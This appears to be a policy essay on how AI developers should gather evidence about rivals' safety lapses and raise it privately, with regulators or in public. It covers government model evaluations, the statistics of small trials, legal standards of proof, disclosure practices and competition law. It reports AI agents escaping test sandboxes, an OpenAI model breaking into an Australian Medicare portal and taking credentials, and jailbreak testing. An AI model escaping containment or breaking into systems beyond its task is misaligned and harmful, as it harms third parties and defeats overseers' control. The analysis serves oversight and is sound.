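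The presentation was political. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The release also mixes sales promotion with safety findings by reporting that one American model costs 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. This is a reason to check the methods before repeating the summary, though it doesn't make the 94% figure wrong.

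Delayed publication is another problem. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that he saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release, and that the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. If so, officials may have held evidence that could have supported or corrected Amodei in February. A government that decides when to publish can also hold back results that don't suit it, and readers would have no way of knowing.

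Even with these faults, CAISI's accusation is far better than Amodei's, because a sceptic can download the same models and try similar attacks. Readers have to trust CAISI's results on the private benchmarks, however.

### Newer evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations in 2026 have been more careful, and some of their findings favour the Chinese developers. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It also found that V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding one would not expect from an agency that only wanted to promote American products.

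CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found mixed results for the safeguards on a Beijing company's model. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, and no publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. Any claim that a model "gives bioweapons information" likewise leaves open whether the information is correct.

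The report is also a good example of how to test someone else's product. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplies; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It also warned that results, especially on safeguards, might differ when the model is used through Z.ai's own service. A hostile tester could make the model look worse by skipping all three steps, without stating anything false.

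In July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

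The same assessment puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on this benchmark, although CAISI's report earlier that month put it at 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. A change in the test setup might explain the difference, which is too small to matter here. But an accusation based on a gap of two or three points would be weak.

In August, the research firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a cybersecurity testing environment developed by UK AISI, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* (2026). *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, adds that the model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet and that no direct harm followed.

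This is weak evidence against Moonshot. Whoever set up the environment made the configuration mistake, and Moonshot isn't known to have broken any rule. The escape does suggest that Kimi K3 will leave a test environment if it finds a way out. To show that it is more likely to do so than competing models, Frontier Security would need to put those models in the same faulty environment and see how many stayed inside. OpenAI's own models had escaped from test environments that summer, so other models may not stay inside either.

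*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek under the same protocol, as part of a broader set of safety tests. Agarwal also tested Kimi K3 in two setups, one on Moonshot's own service and one on another company's servers. This part of the design is better than that of many better-known tests, but the second setup also turned off the model's reasoning and the provider's filter. If Kimi K3 behaved worse there, readers could not tell which change was responsible.

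### How many trials are enough

Suppose a developer sends 20 dangerous requests to a rival's model and gets 3 harmful answers, a rate of 15%. It sends the same requests to its own model and gets 1, a rate of 5%. These results would not be enough to show that the rival's model is three times as dangerous.

An exact confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For x harmful answers in n independent trials, the two ends of the 95% interval are the rates that satisfy:

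P(x or more harmful answers, if the true rate is the lower end) = 0.025

P(x or fewer harmful answers, if the true rate is the upper end) = 0.025

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38% for the rival's 3 in 20, and from about 0.1% to 25% for the accuser's 1 in 20. The rival's true rate could easily be lower than the accuser's.

Two intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so it is better to compare the models directly. Four of the 40 answers were harmful. If the models were equally safe, chance would split those four 3 to 1 or more unevenly about 60% of the time. The data therefore don't show either that the rival is worse or that the two models are equally safe.

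With 200 requests to each model and the same rates, the intervals would narrow to about 10% to 21% and 2% to 9%, and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. Far fewer requests are enough to show a very large gap. If the rival's model answered all 20 requests and the accuser's answered none, the intervals would be 83% to 100% and 0% to 17%. So if DeepSeek's model had no blocks, Amodei could have supported his claim by asking 20 questions and reporting the results in one sentence.

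The arithmetic is valid only if the trials are independent, and 20 rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 20. It is also valid only if the tester reports every result, because someone who tries ten sets of questions and publishes only the worst will often find an alarming gap by chance.

A small sample can show that a rival's model is able to do something, but showing that it does so more often than one's own model takes much more data. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The exact confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, which is nearly useless as an estimate. One success is still enough to show that the model can complete the attack, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it and gives it initial access.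 They add that the simulation had no active defenders.

### Legal limits on gathering evidence

A competitor's right to test a model usually depends on a contract. Developers' terms of use commonly prohibit customers from using a model's output to build competing models, and a company that trains its own models may struggle to prove that it did not train them on output from its safety tests. Test requests for bomb recipes also look like ordinary misuse, so the rival may close the tester's account.

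OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this in 2025 by giving each other permission. But a rival can withdraw permission. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked the special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. An accuser that expects a dispute should therefore save its prompts, the full answers, the dates and the model versions while it still has access. Open-weight models are easier to keep testing, because a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. As a result, developers who publish their weights are more exposed to outside criticism than those who keep them private.

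Trade secret law covers information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A rival's monitoring system or internal test results could easily qualify. American law forbids companies to obtain such information by theft, by bribery or by persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality. It allows them to reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully, so ordinary testing of a released model is unlikely to break trade secret law, even if the terms of use forbid such testing. Using a leaked internal memo is much riskier, even if the memo is accurate.

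Recruits from the rival are the most tempting source, but they have usually signed an agreement not to reveal what they know about their old employer. A manager who asks anyway exposes both the recruit and the company to a lawsuit, and makes it easy for the rival to divert attention from its own conduct. The sensible policy is to tell recruits not to bring confidential information with them.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a recruit who discloses a former employer's trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection doesn't cover disclosing it to the new employer.

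## How much proof each step needs

An accuser with lawfully gathered evidence must still decide whether it has enough for the step it plans to take. If a company's suspicion about a rival is wrong, asking the rival privately wastes a little of the rival's staff time, but making the accusation in a newspaper may lose the rival customers, and many readers will never see the correction. The standard of proof, meaning how probable a claim must be before a given step is justified, should therefore be lower for a private question than for a newspaper accusation.

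### The standards courts use

American courts already vary the standard with the consequences.

| Standard | Rough probability | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Well below 50% | A brief police stop |
| More likely than not ("preponderance of the evidence") | Above 50% | Lawsuits over money |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75 to 80% | Some fraud cases; committing someone to a mental hospital |
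| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 95% | Criminal convictions |

The figures of 50% and above come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of attempts to apply probability theory to trials. They are scholars' interpretations, and some judges decline to define reasonable doubt.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) shows how little evidence a police stop requires. A deputy checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that its owner's licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck without knowing who was driving. The Court ruled that this was enough, because the accuracy required for reasonable suspicion "falls considerably short" of 51%. But the deputy still needed a reason to suspect this particular driver. He would not have had one if he had known that the owner was in his sixties and seen that the driver was a woman in her twenties.

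In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society bears almost all of it. Some courts require clear and convincing evidence of fraud, partly because a mistaken finding could damage the defendant's reputation. A public accusation of unsafe conduct can do similar harm.

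In Addington v. Texas, the state wanted to confine a man indefinitely in a mental hospital. The Supreme Court required more than a preponderance of the evidence because an error could hurt him much more than it could hurt the state. It rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt because psychiatrists might never be able to meet that standard. AI developers have a similar problem. They see so little of each other's work that requiring near certainty would suppress most true accusations along with the false ones.

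### Deriving a threshold

Let p be the probability that the charge is true, F the harm from making the accusation if it is false, and M the harm from staying silent if it is true. Both F and M should include harm to everyone, because a company that ignored the harm to its rival would accuse too readily.

Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is better when:

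(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

Legal theorists use the same reasoning for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 90% probability of guilt. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) defends a version in which judges minimise the expected harm from unjust decisions. *Burden of Proof*, a Yale Law Journal article, compares the problem to medicine, where a doctor should weigh a treatment's benefit to people who have the disease against its harm to people who only seem to have it.

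The table applies the formula to three of an accuser's options, with M set at 20. All the costs are invented.

| Step | Cost if the charge is false (F) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Private question to the rival | 1 | 1/21, or about 5% |
| Confidential report to a regulator | 10 | 10/30, or about 33% |
| Public accusation | 60 | 60/80, or 75% |

The 75% threshold matches the courts' figure for clear and convincing evidence only because of the numbers chosen. If the company's probabilities are accurate, it should expect fewer than a quarter of its public accusations to be false, since it will be well over 75% sure of some of them.

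An accuser can lower F by wording the charge precisely. Northgate, the fictional developer accused of failing to monitor its N-2 model, could refute a precise version of that charge with one log. If that reduced F from 60 to 20, the threshold for publishing would fall to 50%.

The formula compares each step with silence, but a company thinking of going public could usually report to a regulator instead. Suppose a report would prevent 15 of the 20 units of harm if the charge is true. Going public could then prevent at most 5 more, while adding 50 units of harm if the charge is false. The threshold for going public rises to 50/55, or about 91%. If the company has already reported and the regulator has done nothing, going public could prevent all 20 units, and the threshold drops to 50/70, or about 71%.

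### Working out the probability

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate p. In its simplest form it uses odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false.

Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 10% chance that Northgate stopped monitoring N-2. A former Northgate engineer then writes online that the monitoring was off in June. The competitor estimates a 40% chance of seeing such a post if the charge is true, and a 5% chance if it is false, perhaps because the engineer misunderstood something or holds a grudge. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 1/9 to 8/9, which is a probability of 47%. With the invented costs, that is enough to report Northgate to a regulator but too little to accuse it publicly.

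The probability that Northgate is guilty depends partly on how unlikely the charge was before the post appeared. Only 5% of innocent developers would face such a post, but concluding from this alone that Northgate is 95% likely to be guilty would double the correct figure. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

Some evidence that sounds damning has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Careful companies also refuse to comment, so a refusal from Northgate would be weak evidence of misconduct, even if a competitor took it as a sign of guilt. A competitor's accusation may also have a lower ratio than the engineer's, because the competitor could profit from it even if it is false.

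Next, a hospital finds in its logs that an N-2 agent attacked its network for two days before Northgate stopped it. If this is five times more likely without monitoring than with it, the odds rise to 40/9, a probability of about 82%. That is above the 75% threshold for going public, but below the 91% threshold that applies when a regulator would probably fix most of the problem.

The starting figure of 10% is a guess, so the competitor should try others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this with a paternity case in which only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would have matched the genetic evidence. Any starting probability above about 0.8% leads to a final one above 90%, so the court didn't need a precise figure. The case against Northgate depends more on the starting figure. With both pieces of evidence, a starting probability above 7% is enough to pass the 75% threshold. With the engineer's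 post alone, it would have to be above 27%.

The probability must also cover every step of the charge. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project had to be right both that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards and that those safeguards were missing. Someone who gave the first claim a 75% chance, and the second a 90% chance if the first was true, should have given the whole charge about a 68% chance.

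### When two sources are really one

The competitor could multiply by the second ratio only because the hospital's logs and the engineer's post were independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the charge was true, seeing one wouldn't make the other more likely.

Suppose the second item had been a newspaper article saying that monitoring was off, and the reporter's only source was the same engineer. The article would add no evidence, so the probability would stay at 47%. If the source were instead a colleague who had discussed the matter with the engineer, the article might have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the probability to 64%, still too low to justify going public.

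Treating related evidence as independent has sent an innocent person to prison. Sally Clark, an Englishwoman, was tried for murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. But genes or conditions at home can put both children in a family at risk, so one death makes another more likely. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

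Sources can also be partly independent. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, both examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face breach. If the two groups agree, it is less likely that either misread the records, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the records were complete.

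### The objection that nobody can measure the costs

Nobody knows whether a false public accusation is three times as bad as silence about a true one. The usual reply is that the thresholds would stay in the same order even if the numbers were badly wrong. The table keeps the same values of F and varies M.

| Cost of silence (M) | Private question | Confidential report | Public accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
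| 5 | 17% | 67% | 92% |
| 20 | 5% | 33% | 75% |
| 80 | 1% | 11% | 43% |

In every row, a public accusation needs the most proof and a private question the least. So a company that makes a public accusation based on evidence it considers too weak to take to a regulator is probably making a mistake.

But the order of the steps doesn't settle most real decisions. At 47%, the competitor should do no more than ask Northgate privately if M is 5, but it could justify going public if M is 80. Two honest companies could therefore act differently on the same evidence, and a company that wants to accuse a rival can pick a high M. The order itself could be wrong if a regulator can halt a rival's training run, because a mistaken report to the regulator might then do more damage than a mistaken blog post.

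Criminal courts largely avoid this problem by using the same standard of proof whatever the charge. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the same standard applies to war crimes and petty theft. A developer could get some of the same protection by writing down its thresholds before it has a particular rival in mind. It would still have to guess the costs, but it couldn't adjust those guesses to suit the case.

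### The objection from catastrophe

If a rival's carelessness could cause a catastrophe, M may be enormous. With M at one million and F at 60, a public accusation would need a probability of only 0.006%, so almost any rumour would be enough to justify one.

Part of the answer is that M should count only the harm the accusation is expected to prevent. Suppose the alleged breach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and an accusation has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing it. M is then 100, and the threshold is 37.5%.

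False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning, and this cost grows with the stakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will later need to give a true warning about an equally large danger, and that a false accusation now would reduce the chance of anyone acting on it by 20 percentage points. This adds 0.5 × 0.2 × M, or 0.1M, to F. The threshold becomes:

(60 + 0.1M) / (60 + 1.1M)

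As M grows, the threshold approaches 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, and never falls below it.

This reply only partly succeeds. A company that accused rivals at 9% confidence would be wrong most of the time. If the accuser believes that the catastrophe is imminent and nobody will be able to give a later warning, the extra downside disappears.

Comparing the routes helps more. When the stakes are very high, almost any suspicion justifies asking the rival or telling a regulator, and going public needs to be justified by what it would add to those steps. It may add very little if the regulator is competent and quick. But if no regulator can act in time, this reply fails, and the formula does support going public on weak evidence. People who find that unacceptable need another reason to reject it, such as a rule against harming a company that is probably innocent.

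### When a high probability is not enough

Some philosophers think a high probability can never prove a charge by itself. In one thought experiment, a bus hits a colour-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses. Blue Bus is probably responsible, but most people think she shouldn't win a lawsuit on that statistic alone.

Similarly, if eight in ten developers skipped tests they had promised to run, the probability that any one of them had done so would be 80%, which is above the threshold for going public. An accusation based only on that figure would fall on careful and careless developers alike, so it would give nobody a reason to be careful. An accuser should therefore have evidence about the particular company it names, just as the deputy in Kansas needed a reason to suspect a particular driver, though some scholars think the reluctance to rely on statistics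 is just a bias.

The evidence should also be reasonably complete. An 82% estimate deserves less trust if the accuser skipped an obvious and easy check that might have cleared the rival. Here, that check would be asking Northgate for its monitoring log.

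## Raising the concern privately first

The competitor that suspects Northgate of leaving its N-2 model unmonitored could first ask Northgate for its June monitoring log. If Northgate has no log, it can turn the monitoring on, which is what a competitor worried about safety should want.

Asking privately also has risks. It warns Northgate, which could alter its records before a regulator asks for them. It also lets two companies hide a problem that the public ought to know about. Security researchers limit the second risk with coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the responsible party first and publish after an agreed or announced deadline.

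### Google's deadline for other companies' software

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including the products of Google's competitors. For more than a decade, its researchers let the company responsible for the software decide when they could publish their findings. Google Project Zero (2019) found the results unconvincing, because many fixes took over six months and companies never fixed some flaws.

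The team now gives a company 90 days from the report to release a fix. If the company does, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. Otherwise Project Zero publishes on day 90, though it may allow 14 more days if the company commits to releasing a fix in that time. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days. If the company says that the report is wrong or that it won't fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the company's answer.

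In July 2025 Google Project Zero added a trial step to the start of its disclosure process. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publicly names the company and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the change, said the team would still withhold technical details until the deadline. The trial was still running in November 2026, when the team's *Reporting Transparency* page listed new reports to Apple.

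Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show how quickly the companies would have acted without a deadline. But Google's account of the earlier policy suggests the companies would have been slower.

A fixed deadline also protects the accused company, because Google can't time a disclosure to spoil Apple's next launch if it announced the date months earlier. In a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), reader Ian McKellar objected that Google still gains whenever it reduces confidence in competitors' products. He noted that half the flaws listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, and he thought Project Zero's credibility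 depended on holding Google to the same standard. An AI developer that reports its rivals' lapses will need to show that it treats its own the same way.

### The British drug industry's compulsory talks

The PMCPA, which enforces the British drug industry's code of practice, accepts one company's complaint about another only if the complainant has first offered to discuss it with that company. The PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue* describes the process. The complainant normally telephones, then sends written details of each point and the clause it thinks the other company broke. The accused company normally has ten working days to answer every point, or fewer if the two agree that public health or safety requires it. The complainant then has about as long to say which points are unresolved.

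A senior manager from each company must join the last round of talks. If the talks fail, or the accused company refuses them or doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the complaint can go ahead. The complainant must attach the earlier correspondence, and its chief executive must sign or authorise the complaint.

Some of the smaller rules would be worth copying. A company can't argue about one clause in private and then cite a different one in its complaint. The accused company has to raise its own complaints separately, so it can't use them to answer the complaint against it. It can change a practice without admitting a breach, which removes one reason to resist. The requirement to talk first doesn't apply when a company has allegedly broken a formal promise to the PMCPA from an earlier case.

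Australia's drug industry has a similar system. Under Medicines Australia's *Intercompany Dialogue Standards* (2025), the first formal letter fixes the scope of any later complaint. Its *Guidelines for Industry* (2022) add that companies should not use complaints "as a competitive tool". That rule is hard to enforce, but Medicines Australia also requires a senior executive's endorsement, which makes it harder for a sales department to start a dispute on its own.

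This model suits AI developers better than Google's in one respect, because it deals with disputed conduct rather than faulty code. But it depends on the PMCPA. A British drug company answers the letter because it knows the PMCPA will rule on the complaint if it doesn't. No comparable body decides whether an AI developer broke its own safety framework, so Northgate could ignore a competitor's letter.

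### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to access a model without authorisation; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols by February 2026. The Forum has since said that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not describe them, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved.

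In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, which were not members. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Neither use involves a complaint about a member's conduct, and the agreement seems poorly suited to one. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what recipients may do with shared information, such as improving their tests, safeguards and security, and the list doesn't include complaining about another member. If Northgate were a member and admitted its monitoring gap through the Forum, a competitor might break the agreement by telling a regulator. This is uncertain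 because the full agreement isn't public, as a commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. A developer that expects to complain should still rely on evidence from outside the Forum.

The Forum has a good reason for keeping the agreement narrow, since companies will stop sharing problems if doing so exposes them to penalties or helps their competitors. But the narrow scope leaves members without an industry channel for raising suspicions about each other's conduct.

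The agreement also leaves out some frontier developers. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not among them. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

### Why a practice is harder to report than a software flaw

If Northgate denies that its monitoring was off in June, readers can only choose whom to believe, because nobody outside the company can rerun that monitoring. Software flaws are easier to check. Project Zero can send Apple code that triggers a flaw, and Apple's engineers can run it. If a software company denies a flaw, Project Zero can publish the technical details so that other experts can test them.

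Fixes are also harder to check. Researchers can test whether a software patch works, but if Northgate promises to switch on live monitoring, its competitor can't tell whether it did, or whether it later switched the monitoring off. Some breaches can't be fixed, such as launching a model without a promised test. The developer can run the test late, but it can't undo the launch.

A complaint about conduct also implies that someone is at fault. Willis argued that the mere existence of a software flaw should no longer surprise or alarm anyone, which is part of the case for naming companies within a week. Naming a company over a safety practice would alarm customers and amount to an accusation, so AI developers should probably not copy Google's 2025 change. They could publish yearly totals of the concerns they sent and received, without names, so the public could at least see whether anyone was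 raising concerns privately.

A complaint about a practice rarely needs the 90 days allowed for fixing a software flaw, where engineers have to write and test a patch and publishing early could help attackers. Northgate could find its log in an afternoon, so the drug industry's ten working days is a better model for a first answer.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adapts software vulnerability disclosure for flaws in AI models. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one developer's model may work on another's.

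Such a form would have suited Amodei's claim about DeepSeek's model, because it would have prompted him for the missing figures. A claim that staff ignored a monitoring alert would fit the form much less well. The proposal is also meant mainly for independent researchers, so a developer might not extend the legal protection it proposes to a competitor.

### The cost of late notice

OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia shows what can go wrong when a company waits to share bad news. OpenAI was warning a victim, but someone raising a concern about a rival could make the same mistakes.

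On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

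| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |

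For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a security hole in a government server that the government didn't know about, and someone else could have used it during that time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have found the breach by itself.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports Kwon's explanation that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. But the extra weeks didn't make its notice reliable. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys), but OpenAI's later public statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The email therefore gave the agency no reason to change any credentials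 that still worked in September.

Kwon told the hearing that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and send regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An early notice should therefore separate what the sender knows from what it is still checking.

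Using the public inbox added about a day and a half of delay, and the government caused most of the delay after that. But OpenAI took much of the blame. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay. The breach also strengthened his government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Reporting laws don't always force earlier notice. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below their state's reporting threshold.

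### A procedure for AI developers

A developer that suspects a rival could combine the best parts of these models:

1. Contact the right people. Write to the rival's head of safety and its chief lawyer by name, and make sure that someone confirms receipt.
2. Send a specific notice. Include the six elements of a usable charge and whatever evidence the sender can lawfully share, but nothing that could identify an inside source. Ask the rival to preserve its records. American law may already require this if the rival reasonably expects a lawsuit.
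3. Ask for the smallest thing that would settle the matter. For Northgate, this is the monitoring log for 12 June. If the log contains secrets, an outside expert whom both companies trust could inspect it and report only whether monitoring was on.
4. Set a deadline. Ten working days is reasonable for a first answer about a past breach, and a few days if the danger is continuing. If outsiders are being harmed, the sender should warn them and the authorities without waiting for the rival.
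5. State what happens next. Say where the sender will take the matter if the deadline passes, and use the same terms for every rival.

If Northgate produces the log and it shows live monitoring, the competitor should withdraw the concern in writing. A denial without evidence is harder to judge, because an innocent company may also refuse to open its records to a competitor. If 90% of guilty developers and 60% of innocent ones would reply with a bare denial, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the denial would raise a probability of 47% to about 57%. With the invented costs used earlier, that is still enough to report Northgate to a regulator but still too little to accuse it publicly. The denial matters mainly because the competitor no longer has a reason to wait.

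Continuing danger is a stronger reason to escalate. If Northgate promises to restore monitoring by Friday and an N-2 agent attacks another hospital the following week, the competitor shouldn't start another ten-day exchange of letters.

A third reason to go beyond private talks is retaliation, for example if Northgate threatens a lawsuit or tries to identify and punish the engineer who spoke out. Retaliation doesn't prove the original charge, but it makes further private talks risky for the engineer, and a regulator may be able to offer protection. A closed account is weaker evidence of retaliation because an automatic system may have mistaken safety tests for misuse, so the competitor should first ask Northgate why it closed the account.

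An accuser should sometimes go to a regulator before raising the concern privately. A confidential report is safer if the case depends on records that Northgate could easily destroy, or if asking Northgate about the concern would reveal the source. An accuser that skips the private step should be ready to explain why.

### When safety talks become collusion

Competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that unduly restrict competition, and an informal understanding can count as an agreement. A company can tell a rival that it seems to have broken its own rules without making such an agreement, but the legal risk grows when they start discussing what both companies will do next.

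A European case shows that technical talks can break competition law even if nobody discusses prices. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The technology removes harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. At regular technical meetings over more than five years, the carmakers agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far cars could travel between refills. The Commission found that this removed the pressure to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case was separate from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

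Safety teams at two AI developers could drift into something similar. If they agree that live monitoring of internal models isn't worth the cost, each company can skip it without worrying that the other will win customers by being more careful.

An agreement between rivals to be safer can also break competition law. Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a pause with rivals, which would jointly limit what competitors develop. An American court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors may not justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. European law can exempt agreements that benefit consumers enough,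 but developers couldn't be sure how officials would weigh those benefits. A law that imposed the same pause on everyone would carry much less legal risk for the companies.

Developers can still share a good deal. In 2014 the U.S. Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because such information is usually technical, unlike prices or business plans. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on what members share and how they use it reflect similar reasoning. Exactly what developers can share depends on the country and the circumstances, but a rough guide is possible.

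| Usually low risk | Risky |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, security flaws and signs of an attack | Prices, costs and customer lists |
| Test methods, and results for released models | Launch dates and training plans that are not public |
| Evidence that a rival broke a published rule | Agreements to weaken a safeguard or delay a product |

Developers can probably warn each other about patterns of requests that suggest distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs. But if they jointly decide to cut off a particular customer, a court might call it an illegal boycott, especially since they fear, according to Hindustan Times, that cheap imitations will undercut their prices.

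Complaints about a waiting period raise a similar problem, because a developer would have to show when it started using a new model for research. That could reveal its plans to a competitor. The companies could instead give the dates to a neutral outsider who reports only whether each company waited long enough.

In its letter, the competitor can ask Northgate to prove that monitoring was on, or to switch it on. It should not ask Northgate to postpone its next model, offer to postpone its own in return, or promise to keep quiet if Northgate postpones the model. If the two companies made such a deal, either could later report it first, as Daimler did.

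## Reporting to a regulator, and the penalties that can follow

If Northgate ignores the competitor's letter or answers it with only a denial, the competitor can go to the authorities. As of December 2026, it can report Northgate to California, the European Union or the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). From 1 January 2027, it will also be able to report to New York and Illinois.

Legislators designed the reporting routes in most of the new AI laws for employees, customers, or developers reporting their own incidents. A competitor can use these routes too, but it often has to fit its complaint into a form meant for one of those groups.

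| Route | In force | What a competitor can file | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A report of a critical safety incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Probably the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
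| EU AI Act | Since August 2026 for fines on developers of general-purpose models | A complaint, if it builds products on an AI model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC | For decades | A complaint about any unfair or deceptive practice | Usually nothing for a first offence |

### California

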